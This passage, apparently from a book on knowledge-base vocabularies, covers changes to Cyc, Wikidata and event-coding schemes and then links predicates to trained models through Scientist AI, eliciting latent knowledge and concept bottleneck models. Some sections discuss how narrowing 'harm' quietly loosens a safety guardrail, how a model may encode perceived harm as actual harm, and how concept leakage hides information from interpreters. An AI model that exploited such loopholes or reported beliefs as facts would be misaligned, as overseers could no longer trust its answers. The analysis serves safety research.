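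A model with access to Wikidata can also look up a case whose answer it already knows. Before counting miners who died in accidents, it could open the entry for a known victim and see which property the editors used to record this. It should check several entries, since any one might be unusual.

### The missing evaluation of Cyc

No one has published figures for Cyc like those that Álvez and colleagues produced for SUMO. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Gary Marcus complained in 2015 that there was no published systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, abilities and limits. Several organisations had tested it privately without publishing the results. A year later, Davis suggested that Cycorp could even design its own test, as long as Cyc clearly excelled at it.

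Halo is a partial exception, but it tested only a small part of Cyc on one narrow subject. Tudor and colleagues note that outsiders still can't easily judge how much Cyc covers, because it is proprietary.

Cycorp argues that people can check Cyc's answers one at a time. Lenat and Marcus, writing together eight years after Marcus's complaint, point out that a user can read every step of Cyc's reasoning and audit the source of each piece of knowledge. Cycorp could also cite customers who relied on Cyc, such as the Cleveland Clinic, which ran 275 queries every quarter to report its surgical results to the Society of Thoracic Surgeons.

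Inspecting a query's answers is useful, but it doesn't reveal the answers the query missed. One of the clinic's queries returned 1,132 results. A doctor could have checked the reasoning behind any of them, but had no list of the patients missed because of an absent axiom or a mismatched record. Measuring how many were missed requires a second list of patients from another source.

The clinic had kept more than a thousand queries that its staff had processed by hand, and Lenat and colleagues planned to use them as training examples. Running the same queries through Cyc and comparing its lists of patients with the staff's would have shown how many patients each method missed.

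## Changing the vocabulary after people depend on it

The Cleveland Clinic used the same 275 queries every quarter to report its surgical results. If Cycorp had narrowed the definition of a complication between two quarters, the clinic's figures would have improved without any surgeon doing anything differently. Builders can change a vocabulary freely while nobody uses it, but once people have saved queries and published answers, a change also affects that work, often without any error message.

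### What each kind of change breaks

Every vocabulary has to change eventually. New things turn up that it can't describe: a list of pollutants from 1985 would have no entry for microplastics. People also notice that two predicates mean the same thing, or that one predicate means two things, or that a definition is simply wrong. In the factory vocabulary, the changes might look like this:

| Change | Example | Saved queries | Old answers |
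|---|---|---|---|
| Add a predicate | `worsensIllness`, beside `causesIllness` | Still run, but can miss facts that people now enter under the new name | Still correct |
| Merge two | `sickenedBy` becomes part of `causesIllness` | Find nothing under the old name | Easy to combine, if nobody counted a case twice |
| Split one | Short and lasting illnesses get separate predicates | Someone has to choose between the new names | Impossible to divide without the original evidence |
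| Redefine one | `harms` stops covering lost income | Run normally and return something different | Not comparable with new ones |
| Delete one | `harms` disappears | Fail or find nothing | Nobody can reproduce them |

Redefining a predicate is the most dangerous of these changes because it causes no visible failure. A query that suddenly returns nothing will at least prompt someone to investigate.

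### Cyc's rewrite

Cyc's team made its biggest changes around 1990, when it replaced frames with logic, a single pool of assertions with contexts, and certainty factors with default truth. A program could do much of the conversion from frames to logic. If the frame for coke had a `hardness` slot with the value "high", the program could write `hardness(Coke, High)`. Converting certainty factors was as easy, but doing so lost information. Assertions entered at 0.95 and 0.96 would both become true by default, and someone had to add a priority wherever their ranking mattered.

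Contexts were harder, because a program couldn't tell what whoever wrote an old assertion had taken for granted, such as there being enough light to see people's noses. Cyc had about half a million entries in 1989. Spending five minutes choosing a context for each would have taken about 21 person-years, or a fifth of all the work on Cyc up to 1995. Leaving the old assertions in one broad context would have saved most of that time but kept their assumptions hidden.

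Lenat wrote in 1995 that builders should be willing to make fundamental changes when avoiding them would sacrifice the system's future stability. He reported that the team had entered a million axioms by hand, but not how many of those it had previously entered as frames. His advice was easier to follow in 1990 than it would be later, because most of the people using Cyc then were also building it.

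### OpenCyc and ResearchCyc

Cycorp released OpenCyc, a free version of Cyc, in 2002. Bergman (2017), in *Fare Thee Well, OpenCyc*, reports at least 60,000 downloads. OpenCyc grew from about 47,000 concepts in release 0.9 to 239,000 in version 4.0, the last release, in mid-2012. Cycorp kept changing the full Cyc after that, so a term could have one set of axioms inside the company and an older set in OpenCyc.

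In March 2017 Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc without notice, explaining that "fragmenting" Cyc had led to divergence and confused users. Bergman suspected there were other reasons. The previous summer, senior staff had said a major new release was imminent. But several of OpenCyc's advocates had left the company, and the venture capital meant to fund Lucid had never arrived.

About 99 per cent of UMBEL, a vocabulary for connecting web data, came straight from OpenCyc. Bergman, who worked on UMBEL, says this was deliberate, so that people who linked their data to UMBEL could go on to use Cyc for more advanced reasoning. UMBEL's terms still worked after OpenCyc's withdrawal, but the free route into Cyc was gone. Bergman's newer project, KBpedia, was unaffected because its builders, who disliked how Cyc handled events and actions, had already replaced Cyc's top-level categories.

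Cycorp said in 2017 that it would keep supporting ResearchCyc, the larger version for researchers, but closed it in 2019. Part of OpenCyc survives in the Qualitative Reasoning Group's *NextKB*, a free knowledge base from Northwestern University, because its licence allowed anyone to reuse it. Someone who needs to repeat a question in ten years is therefore safer with a downloadable file under an open licence than with a better vocabulary on a company's server.

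### Moving Freebase into Wikidata

When Google decided in 2014 to close Freebase, it offered the contents to Wikidata. In the discussion under the *Announcement*, a user asked whether the two schemas (their sets of types and properties) matched, and what would happen to user-created schemas.

They matched badly. Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues (2016), in *From Freebase to Wikidata*, report that Freebase had about 37,700 properties and Wikidata about 1,800. Working by hand with Wikidata's editors, they matched around 360, under 1 per cent of Freebase's total. Far fewer facts than Freebase held made it across:

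| Stage | Facts or statements |
|---|---|
| Everything in Freebase | 3 billion |
| Left after removing names, identifiers, types and material with licensing problems | 442 million |
| About a topic that had a matching Wikidata item | 64 million |
| Used to make Wikidata statements | 31 million |
| New statements for Wikidata, after removing duplicates | 14 million |

The main obstacle was matching topics, not properties. Only 9.5 per cent of Freebase's 48 million topics had a matching Wikidata item, partly because Freebase listed millions of things that Wikidata didn't, such as 11.3 million musical recordings. Among 580,000 facts that people had reviewed and whose topics did match, about 90 per cent could be converted with the 360 properties, which were 1 per cent of the total. That is encouraging for anyone moving data, but a saved question that uses one of the other 37,000 properties still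 can't be carried over.

Freebase's properties didn't always match Wikidata's exactly, either. Freebase had one property for parents, while Wikidata has *father* and *mother*, so the researchers chose between them by the parent's gender. But Freebase's property also covered step-parents, and the stored facts alone weren't enough to tell them from other parents, so a converted entry could give somebody two fathers. The researchers also dropped exact dates before 1920 because Freebase hadn't recorded whether they followed the Julian or the Gregorian calendar.

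Wikidata's editors refused a fully automatic import after finding errors such as Boston classed as a person. The researchers built a tool that let editors approve or reject statements one at a time. By January 2016, just over a hundred people had made about 90,000 decisions, which is under 1 per cent of the 14 million statements.

### Deleting a property that other sites use

Renaming a Wikidata property breaks very little, because queries refer to it by number. Deleting one can break more. When editors discussed deleting *demonym*, which records what people from a place are called, such as "Parisian" for Paris, they found that some Wikipedia editions relied on it.

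A template for the information box in articles about towns can fetch a value from Wikidata by the property's number. If the property is deleted, that line vanishes from every article that uses the template, and the Wikipedia editors who notice may never have seen the deletion discussion on Wikidata. Copying the data to a new property first doesn't help until each Wikipedia edition has updated its template to use it. Koutsiana and colleagues found that deletion was slower than creation, and this is a good reason for it to be.

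Redefining *demonym* could do more harm than deleting it. If editors decided that it should hold only the masculine form, the boxes would still show plausible words instead of a blank line that someone might notice. Wikimedia can track which of its own pages use a property, but nobody has a list of the saved queries and programs on other people's computers that use it.

### Splitting Wikidata's query service

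Queries can also break when no definition changes. When the Wikimedia Foundation split Wikidata's query service, every property kept its meaning, but the data ended up in two parts that don't overlap. According to Lubiana, Rasberry and Mietchen, in *The Wikidata Query Service Split and its Impact on the Scholarly Graph*, the scholarly part has fewer items than the main part (45 million against 77 million) but slightly more than half of all the triples.

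Suppose someone had saved the query "Which papers study the chemicals that the factory discharged?" The main part contains the discharge and the chemicals, but the statements about which chemicals each paper covers are in the scholarly part. The query now finds no papers when sent to the main service, and a reader might conclude that nobody has studied the chemicals.

The query's author can repair it by marking which lines the program should send to the other service. Hanski, Crum and Taelman, in *Observations on automated client-side query federation over Wikidata SPARQL endpoints*, point out that this makes extra work and assumes people know which data are where, which isn't obvious. The rules put an item in the scholarly part if it has a certain property or belongs to one of 49 classes, which include "scholarly article" and, oddly, "Bachelor of Literature". An editor who corrects a paper's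 class could therefore move it out of reach of a query that used to find it.

The split most visibly affected Scholia, a website that builds profiles of researchers and topics from Wikidata. *The April 2025 Scholia hackathon* describes how volunteers tested each of its more than 350 queries separately in unpaid weekend sessions. According to Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*, an unsplit copy of the old service would be available only until December 2025, and with limited availability. The volunteers eventually rewrote the queries for QLever, different software that could search all the data together. By February 2026, the site had more than 400 prepared queries (The Signpost, 2026). Someone with one saved query and no team would have had the same problem with less help.

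### From CAMEO to PLOVER

Political scientists have seen the vocabulary change in data used for forecasting. In the early 2000s, Deborah Gerner, Philip Schrodt and others developed a set of codes called CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations). Programs extract who did what to whom from news reports and record the "what" as a CAMEO code. ICEWS, a crisis-forecasting project that began at DARPA, used these codes for events going back to 1995.

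CAMEO has 20 main categories and more than 200 finer codes. Its designers made it for studying mediation, and it repeats the same distinctions in many places. It has separate codes for appealing for, demanding, promising, refusing and providing economic aid, and similar codes for military and humanitarian aid. Many of the codes are hard for a program to tell apart. PLOVER, the Political Language Ontology for Verifiable Event Records, replaces them with 16 event types and records the subject, such as military or economic, separately, so any type can be combined with any subject without a code for each pair.

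ICEWS ended in 2023, and its successor, POLECAT, uses PLOVER. Researchers can translate many old CAMEO records into PLOVER types, but can't reverse the translation. For example, PLOVER has one type for requests, which covers both CAMEO's appeals and its demands. Suppose a government makes 40 appeals and 10 demands one month, and 20 appeals and 30 demands the next. Its tone has hardened, which a forecaster may want to see, but both months have 50 requests in PLOVER.

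Even where the categories match, event counts may differ because POLECAT also uses different software to read the news and a different mix of sources. A jump in recorded protests at the changeover might not reflect any change in actual protests. The two data sets overlap for several years, so researchers can measure the jump for each type of event. A forecasting model trained on ICEWS would still need translated data, and probably retraining, before anyone could trust it with POLECAT's events.

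### When "harm" gets narrower

Suppose version 1 of the factory vocabulary counts both illness and lost income as harm, and version 2 counts only illness. A regulator puts the factory question to Scientist AI's Predictor in March using version 1, and in June using version 2. In between, new clinic records make illness look more likely. If someone had asked both versions each time, the answers would have been:

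| Definition of harm | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1: illness or lost income | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Version 2: illness only | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The regulator publishes 0.60 and then 0.25, and the discharge seems to have become less worrying. Under either definition, the probability of harm rose. The published change splits into a part from the new definition and a part from the new evidence:

$$0.25 - 0.60 = (0.15 - 0.60) + (0.25 - 0.15) = -0.45 + 0.10$$

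This split applies the new definition first. Applying the new evidence first gives +0.06 for the evidence and −0.41 for the definition. The regulator could not correct all the old answers by adding the same number to each, because the gap between the definitions depends on the evidence.

If the March answer to version 2 is missing, nobody can work it out from the published 0.60. Every illness also counts as harm under version 1, so the missing answer could be anything up to 0.60. Asking the June model about March won't recover it either if that model has since trained on the clinic records.

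Narrowing the definition of harm can also weaken a safeguard. Suppose the software withholds any answer that would raise the probability of harm by more than 0.01. Releasing one answer raises it by 0.012 under version 1 but only 0.004 under version 2, because most of the expected damage is financial and version 2 doesn't count it. The software blocks the answer before the change and releases it afterwards, although nobody decided to accept more risk. Anyone who changes a predicate that a safeguard uses should have to justify it as they would a change to the threshold.

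### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to number the versions and store the version number with every question and answer. Readers could then at least see that 0.60 and 0.25 came from different definitions. Numbering each predicate separately isn't enough, because `harms` may depend on `causesIllness`, whose definition may change while the version number of `harms` stays the same. Numbering each release of the whole vocabulary is simpler, but then every small correction makes all the old answers look out of date, and someone has to record which changes affect which questions.

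A stricter rule is to freeze definitions. Builders may add `harms2`, but may never change what `harms` means. Saved queries then keep their original meaning, but old predicates accumulate and newcomers will sometimes pick the wrong one, which is the near-neighbour problem again. Marking old predicates as outdated helps, provided that query-writing tools display the warning.

A predicate's meaning may change even if its wording stays the same. In January 2006 the US limit for arsenic in drinking water fell from 50 to 10 micrograms per litre, so water with 20 micrograms per litre went from legal to illegal. If a predicate means "above the legal limit", its definition should include the date of the limit. It is reasonable to ask about either limit, but a chart that switches from the old one to the new one will show a sudden rise in contamination even if the water has not changed.

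Asking both versions side by side gives the best comparison. If `harms` had been frozen, the regulator could have repeated the old question and seen the answer rise from 0.60 to 0.66. Asking both versions would also have shown illness alone rising from 0.15 to 0.25. For a trained model, asking both requires little besides computing time. With 500 saved questions and ten versions of the vocabulary, each round would take 5,000 questions instead of 500. For hand-entered data, people must judge each case under both definitions, which can nearly double the work. Most projects would therefore have to limit the overlap to a year or a sample of cases.

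None of this helps if the old data or the old model is gone. Ferranti and colleagues could compare constraint violations four years apart because they had copies of Wikidata from both dates. An archive for a Predictor would need to include the vocabulary, the saved questions with their contexts, the model itself, and software that can still run it. Storing all this costs little compared with training the model. Keeping it usable is harder, and a developer may also have a reason, such as a security flaw, not to keep an old model available for comparison.

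## Connecting predicates to what a trained model has learned

Storing a vocabulary and a trained model in the same archive does not connect them. The model consists of billions of numbers, none of them labeled "harm". Cyc, SUMO and Wikidata did not need such a connection because people entered the statements, and those who read the answers supplied the meaning of the words.

### What a name does in Cyc

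Lenat and Marcus explain how Cyc could work out that someone watching their daughter take her first step is probably smiling. The argument uses six rules of thumb, including versions of these three:

```
if parent(x, y), then loves(x, y)
if loves(x, y) and x sees y accomplish something, then happy(x)
if happy(x), then smiles(x)
```

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against trusting names like these. McDermott's essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, made fun of programmers who call a procedure `UNDERSTAND` and then believe that it understands something. It advised them to call the procedure `G0034` instead and see whether anyone was still convinced.

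The three rules fit crying as well as smiling, and renaming `loves`, `happy` and `smiles` to `G17`, `G18` and `G19` would not change Cyc's reasoning. Likewise, swapping `harms` and `benefits` everywhere leaves every proof intact.

Adding axioms narrows what a predicate can mean. A rule that smiling raises the corners of the mouth excludes crying as the meaning of "smiling", provided that `mouth` and `raises` already mean something. Other rules constrain those terms in turn, and with 25 million assertions there may be few consistent ways left to reinterpret the whole set. But a person still has to recognise that the set describes our world, which Cyc's users do by reading the names. For a few terms, they can rely on measurements instead. Rules written at the Cleveland Clinic, for example, tied "enlarged" to a diameter in centimetres. Nobody could write such a rule for `harms`, because no instrument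 measures harm.

Connecting predicates to a trained model is harder in one way, because the model's internal states are not labeled with names. But its advantage over Cyc is that it has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people apply the word "harm" to particular cases.

### How Scientist AI uses language as the link

In most probabilistic models, a variable gets its meaning from labelled examples. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, contrasts this with Scientist AI, where a variable gets its meaning from text that describes it, such as "The discharge harmed Ana". Every statement that can be written defines its own variable, so the network has to generalise from the statements it has seen to new ones, as language models already do with new sentences.

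The design depends on how the training data store each record. LawZero reserves the factual form for direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven results. Everything else goes in as something that somebody said. For the factory, that might look like this:

| Record | How the training data would store it |
|---|---|
| An instrument read 40 micrograms of solvent per litre | As a fact |
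| A doctor wrote that the solvent caused Ana's liver disease | As something the doctor wrote |
| The company announced that the discharge was harmless | As something the company said |
| The discharge harmed Ana | Not stored, because nobody observed it |

The last row is the latent variable, which the model has to learn from the other three rows. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include "x is true" among the possible reasons for a claim whenever a record contains someone's claim that x. The Predictor then has to assign a probability to x, even though the records don't include whether x is true.

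Suppose the Predictor starts with a probability of 0.2 that the discharge was harmful. From other factories it has estimated that companies call a discharge harmless 95 per cent of the time when it is, and 80 per cent of the time when it isn't. It has also estimated that residents report illness after 70 per cent of harmful discharges and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If the two kinds of statement are independent once the truth is fixed, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of harm by one ratio for each:

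$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.80}{0.95}\times\frac{0.70}{0.10}\approx 1.47$$

Odds of 1.47 are a probability of about 0.60. The press release alone would have lowered the probability only from 0.20 to 0.17, since the company would probably have issued it either way. Copying the release onto a thousand websites shouldn't lower it much further. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet flooded with the claim that the Earth is flat, from which the system would mainly learn about the people who say so.

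Nobody has yet shown that training works like this at scale. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, and Bengio and colleagues present their claims about meaning as assumptions that would have to be tested in any real system.

### Where the labels run out

The rates in that calculation are a weak point because the Predictor can learn how often residents complain about harmful discharges only if its variable "harmful" already identifies which discharges are harmful.

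In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues described a general form of this difficulty and called it eliciting latent knowledge. A capable model may have worked out something that people can't check, and its developers want to train it to report what it found. But they have labelled examples only for cases that people can check. In those cases, a model that reports whether the discharge harmed anyone scores the same as one that reports whether people would conclude that it had.

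| Discharge | Did it harm anyone? | Would people conclude that it did? |
|---|---|---|
| Acid that burned swimmers | Yes | Yes |
| Clean cooling water | No | No |
| Smelly but harmless dye | No | Yes |
| Odourless solvent that causes liver disease years later | Yes | No |

Training on the top two rows can't distinguish between the columns. Adding the bottom two rows makes the problem worse if people label them on the spot, because their labels will match the right-hand column.

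Scientist AI doesn't need a person to label each discharge, but the same confusion between actual and perceived harm can still arise in the latent variable, which is supposed to explain complaints, press releases and news stories. "People downstream thought the discharge was harmful" explains complaints better than actual harm does, because people complain about the dye and not about the solvent. The network could end up using the words "the discharge harmed people" to mean that people thought it did.

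Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words also appear in medical measurements, translations, arguments and contradictions across many subjects. A single meaning that works in all of these takes less information to encode than a special hidden one, so training should favour it. They also expect training to favour facts over opinions as explanations, because the state of the world usually causes the opinions.

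This is a good argument against an exotic hidden meaning, but "what people believed to be harmful" is about as short as the intended meaning and fits most of what people write. Which meaning the model learns probably depends on how many records, such as blood tests and death certificates from years later, contradict what people believed at the time.

When an audience member asked which part of the plan was likely to be hard, Bengio named this one. He couldn't completely rule out that a latent variable's meaning would drift, and suggested testing whether the system uses words as an ordinary language model does. Those tests would detect "harm" taking on a strange meaning, but they could miss a drift towards opinion, because ordinary language models also learn from what people write.

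Bengio and colleagues list other tests, including paraphrases, translations and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about a fact or a claim. The pairs look most useful here. For the smelly dye, a tester could ask for the probability that the discharge harmed people, and then the probability that residents said it did. A Predictor that always gives similar answers to both questions in such pairs does not distinguish facts from claims.

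Bengio also argues for a weaker guarantee, which he says doesn't solve the problem but is enough for safety. With enough data and computing power, the Predictor might fail to report something it could have deduced, but its confident answers would be correct. People could then treat an uncertain answer as a reason not to act. The guarantee assumes that the question means what the asker thinks it means. If "harm" has come to mean only the harm people notice, a confident "no" about the solvent is correct in that sense but still dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which the Explainer would never reveal.

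### Three ways to pose the factory question

Scientist AI's published design uses free text. Alternatives are to give the model a fixed vocabulary with labelled cases for each predicate, or to have a language model write new predicates for each question.

| Design | What the asker supplies | What ties the words to the world | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | A formula such as `causesIllness(Discharge1, Ana)` | Cases that people have judged | The cases are unlike the one in question |
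| Free text | An English sentence | How people use those words | The model picks a reading that the asker didn't intend |
| Predicates on demand | An English sentence | A program written for the question | The program contains a bad guess |

Producing 200 labelled cases for each of 500 predicates, at ten minutes per case, would take about eight person-years, compared with a little over three for writing ten rules per predicate. But the cases can include awkward ones, like Ana's poisoning with a second plant upstream, so people have to decide what the predicate covers before training starts.

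The cases will also be a biased sample. People can most easily establish that a chemical made someone ill when the dose was high and the symptoms came quickly. A network trained on such cases might tie `causesIllness` to sudden poisoning and give a low probability when a chemical damages the liver slowly. One check is to train on the quick poisonings and test on slow illnesses whose causes were established by later research, such as the cancers that appear decades after people breathe in asbestos.

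Free text needs no predefined vocabulary, so nobody has to foresee the fisherman's lost income, but there is also no agreed definition to inspect. The designers of Scientist AI still have to describe harm for its guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues let them do so in ordinary language. They say that a definition able to withstand an optimiser looking for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs can be rougher because it only affects the guardrail, and the Predictor can be cautious across several readings of it.

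Predicates on demand come from work by Lionel Wong and colleagues, who in 2023 had a language model translate English into a probabilistic program, meaning a program that makes random choices and can work backwards from an observed result to the choices that probably led to it. In one of their examples, about tug-of-war, players have hidden strengths and sometimes don't try hard. The language model translated sentences about who had beaten whom, and the program inferred who was strong. In 2025 Wong and others extended this to programs that a language model writes afresh for each situation. For the factory, it might write this:

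```
contaminated = flip(0.3)
rate  = 0.003 if contaminated else 0.002
cases = binomial(5000, rate)
condition(cases == 15)
return contaminated
```

`flip(0.3)` is true 30 per cent of the time. The program gives each of 5,000 residents a chance of liver disease, keeps only the runs with 15 cases, and returns the fraction of those runs in which the water was contaminated, which is 0.56.

The predicate `contaminated` didn't exist before somebody asked the question, and a reader can see that it raises the rate of liver disease from two per thousand to three. McDermott's warning still applies to the name, because the program would run the same way if the variable stood for an outbreak of hepatitis.

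The language model guessed these numbers. If it had guessed four cases per thousand for contaminated water, the answer would have been 0.39, because 15 cases would then be fewer than expected. Wong and colleagues tested their 2025 system on descriptions of sports contests and found that its judgments matched people's more closely than a language model's alone did. This is encouraging for modelling human reasoning, but people's judgments are a poor standard for whether water contains an odourless solvent.

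Every new program also has its own vocabulary. If a regulator asks again in June, the new program may have a variable called `toxicRelease` with a different effect on the illness rate, and nobody can compare the two answers. Saving the program and reusing its definitions would fix that. A project that kept doing this would gradually build a fixed vocabulary of predicates that people had needed at least once.

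### Forcing an answer through named concepts

Experiments with concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, come closest to tying a vocabulary into a network. A network that identifies birds, for example, first predicts features that people have named, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then chooses a species using only those predictions. A person can correct a wrong wing colour and have the network choose again.

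The concept values in such a network can carry information about other things. Suppose the network uses two concepts, "solvent in the water" and "drinks river water", to predict whether a resident will fall ill. Age also affects the risk, but there is no concept for it. During training, the network can learn to set the solvent concept to 0.91 for old residents and 0.94 for young ones, and the final step can learn to use the difference. The predictions become more accurate, but a person looking at the value sees only that solvent is very likely. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this information leakage, which it defines as the learned representation carrying information from outside the chosen set of concepts.

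Rounding each concept to yes or no prevents most of the leakage. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that exact probabilities give higher accuracy but leak, while rounded concepts, with the two halves of the network trained separately, leak much less but give significantly lower accuracy.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that the chosen set of concepts fundamentally limits this trade-off. If age were on the list, training would not push the network to encode it in the decimals. A missing predicate in Cyc stops people from asking a question, but in a bottleneck it can lead the network to change what the other predicates mean.

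*Caption Bottleneck Models* replaces the fixed list of concepts with free text. One model writes a caption for an image, and a separate classifier chooses the label from the caption alone. Because the two train independently, training the classifier can't lead the captioning model to hide signals in its captions. The captions can mention anything, but this leaves no fixed set of predicates to define or check.

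### Steerling-8B and its 33,732 concepts

In August 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extended the method to Steerling-8B, a moderately sized language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. To get the model's concepts, the builders had language models tag a sample of the training text, then grouped the tags and named the groups. This gave 33,732 labels, nearly as many as Cyc has predicates. A smaller program then applied these labels to 11 billion passages.

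Just before Steerling chooses a word, a concept layer splits the network's internal state into parts that add up. The score of each possible word is then a plain sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{named concepts} + \text{unnamed concepts} + \text{remainder}$$

The model forms about 100,000 unnamed concepts of its own. Because only addition is involved, a program can compute exactly how much each concept contributed to a word.

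Named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88 per cent of the total size of the contributions. Because the figure combines the two, it doesn't show how much comes from concepts with labels a person can read. The builders could have reached 100 per cent automatically by dropping the remainder, but they kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

The concept layer seems to reduce capability only a little. In tests on smaller models, it only slightly changed how quickly errors fall as computing power grows, and it makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling's parameters. The effect is probably small partly because Steerling's bottleneck is wide. Information that the named concepts miss can pass through the unnamed ones or the remainder, whereas a bird classifier with rounded concepts has no such alternative route.

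The builders also checked the names with people. They showed annotators the words most typical of each of 100 sampled concepts. Annotators found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of their judgments and noise in 17 per cent. Other annotators then rated names for 34 concepts without knowing who had written them. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, the human ones 3.50, and the name of a similar but different concept 2.72. So a language model can name a word list at least as well as a person. To test separately whether the network's variable tracks the named concept, a language model judged how well the words that each concept promotes match its name, and gave an average of 3.77 out of 5.

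A concept variable can still carry information that its label leaves out, which is called leakage. In the paper's example, a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its computed contribution would still be exactly right, but the label would describe only part of what the variable does. To discourage leakage, the builders replaced the network's own concept values with the labels at least half of the time during training, which removed any extra information in those values. But the overlap between named and unnamed concepts still rose sharply in the last third of pretraining. A late version of the model also didn't respond reliably when the builders turned concepts up to steer it, which they attributed partly to the lack of such steering in training.

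The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises the worry that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable while the labelled concepts have no effect on its decisions. The simplest version of this can't happen in Steerling, because the concepts are part of the sum that produces each word. But the concept layer comes after the rest of the network, which may have already determined the answer. The concepts' contributions to that sum show which concepts favoured a word at the last step, but they can leave out most of the computation that led to it.

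Steerling's concepts also differ from Cyc's predicates in that they take no arguments. A label marks a passage as related to a topic, so a concept for poisoning would apply both to "the discharge poisoned Ana" and to "the discharge poisoned nobody". It couldn't record who poisoned whom. The factory question requires a relation between a discharge and an illness, which Steerling's labels don't provide.

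### Which of the earlier problems remain

A trained model removes much of the need to write inferences by hand. Nobody has to enter that a melted statue is no longer a statue, or that people who drink from a river are exposed to what is in it. The model can also match "Model9000IDE" to a type of heart valve and recognise different ways of writing the same illness, work that took up much of the clinic's time.

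Connecting predicates to what a model has learned doesn't settle disputes over what harm means, such as whether the second plant upstream excuses the factory. Any fixed vocabulary also leaves some concepts out, and in a concept bottleneck model these gaps lead to leakage, where the scores for the named concepts carry information about other things.

Versions of a predicate are harder to manage when it is connected to a trained model. In Cyc, a predicate's meaning changes when someone edits an axiom, but retraining a model can tie the same symbol to something slightly different while its written definition stays the same. Anyone who keeps labelled cases for a predicate should therefore rerun them after every round of training, even if the vocabulary has not changed.

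The new problem is a predicate that looks right but is tied to the wrong thing. People can find a bad link in SUMO by reading it, as Álvez and colleagues did with "homemade" and `Making`, but a network has no such entry to read. One way to look for a predicate in a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover the predicate from the network's internal states. However, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

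Testing answers against axioms won't reveal this kind of mistake either. Suppose a model has tied `poisoned` to "people say she was poisoned" and `ill` to "people say she was ill". Everyone who says that Ana was poisoned also thinks that she was ill, so the model will never give poisoning a higher probability than illness, and it will pass the test even though its answers are about what people say. Only cases where what people say differs from what happened can expose the mistake, such as the harmless dye and the odourless solvent, and people need to have found out the truth about those cases some other way.

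### The case for a hybrid

Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that a trustworthy general AI would have to combine language models with formal reasoning like Cyc's. They wrote that language models were fluent and broad but unreliable, while people could inspect Cyc's arguments but its knowledge and its English were often not good enough. Each could be used to check the other, since a person might distrust a language model's claim if no logical argument supported it, and distrust one of Cyc's conclusions if it resembled nothing people had written.

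They also thought Cyc could produce training data. People rarely write down that other people believe cats can breathe, because everyone knows it, and ChatGPT had got a question of this kind wrong. Cyc could generate millions or billions of such statements. Current models need this less, but another of their proposals would still help someone building a vocabulary. Cyc has templates that turn its formulas into English. A language model could translate those sentences back into CycL, and a program could correct its translations by comparing them with the original formulas. This would turn Cyc's 25 million assertions into exercises with known answers.

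Lenat and Marcus report that, in a first attempt at translation, GPT-3 wrote a CycL formula for a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a particular date. The formula amazed the Cyc team at first, but a closer reading showed that it had the date touching the blue object, and that several predicates had wrong names or the wrong number of arguments. Current models write formal languages far better, but translation exercises would still teach them which formula goes with which sentence, not whether a sentence about harm is true of a particular river.

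An earlier project with the Cleveland Clinic comes closer to that. Researchers had data linking patients' genetic mutations to their diseases, but many of the correlations were noise. For each correlation, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it, for example from a mutation to a protein and eventually to early osteoporosis. A chain often implied something else that would have to be true, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patients' records.

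The factory investigators could do the same. A trained model might find that liver disease is more common downstream. If the solvent is the cause, a few axioms about water and exposure imply that households with their own deep wells should have fewer cases than neighbours who drink from the river. They can count those cases without first agreeing on what "harm" means or relying on a person's label, which might be mistaken.

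A formal language for questioning a trained model can have a much smaller vocabulary than one that has to hold everything a system knows, because the model holds the knowledge. Ontoprise's chemistry program did about as well as any of its competitors with only 47 relations. Critics object that researchers have tried for decades to map a formal language onto reality, and that it may be impossible. Cyc is the obvious evidence for this, after 2,000 person-years of work, but the objection is weaker against a language used only to ask questions.

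The objection is also stronger for some predicates than for others. A laboratory can connect "solvent above 40 micrograms per litre" to the river with an instrument, and a hospital can connect "liver disease" to a patient with a blood test and a biopsy. No comparable test exists for `harms`, or for `causes` in a single patient whose illness might have come from something else. A designer could define harm through things people can eventually count, such as extra cases of liver disease or a fall in fishermen's income. People could then at least correct the model's answers about those once they had the counts.
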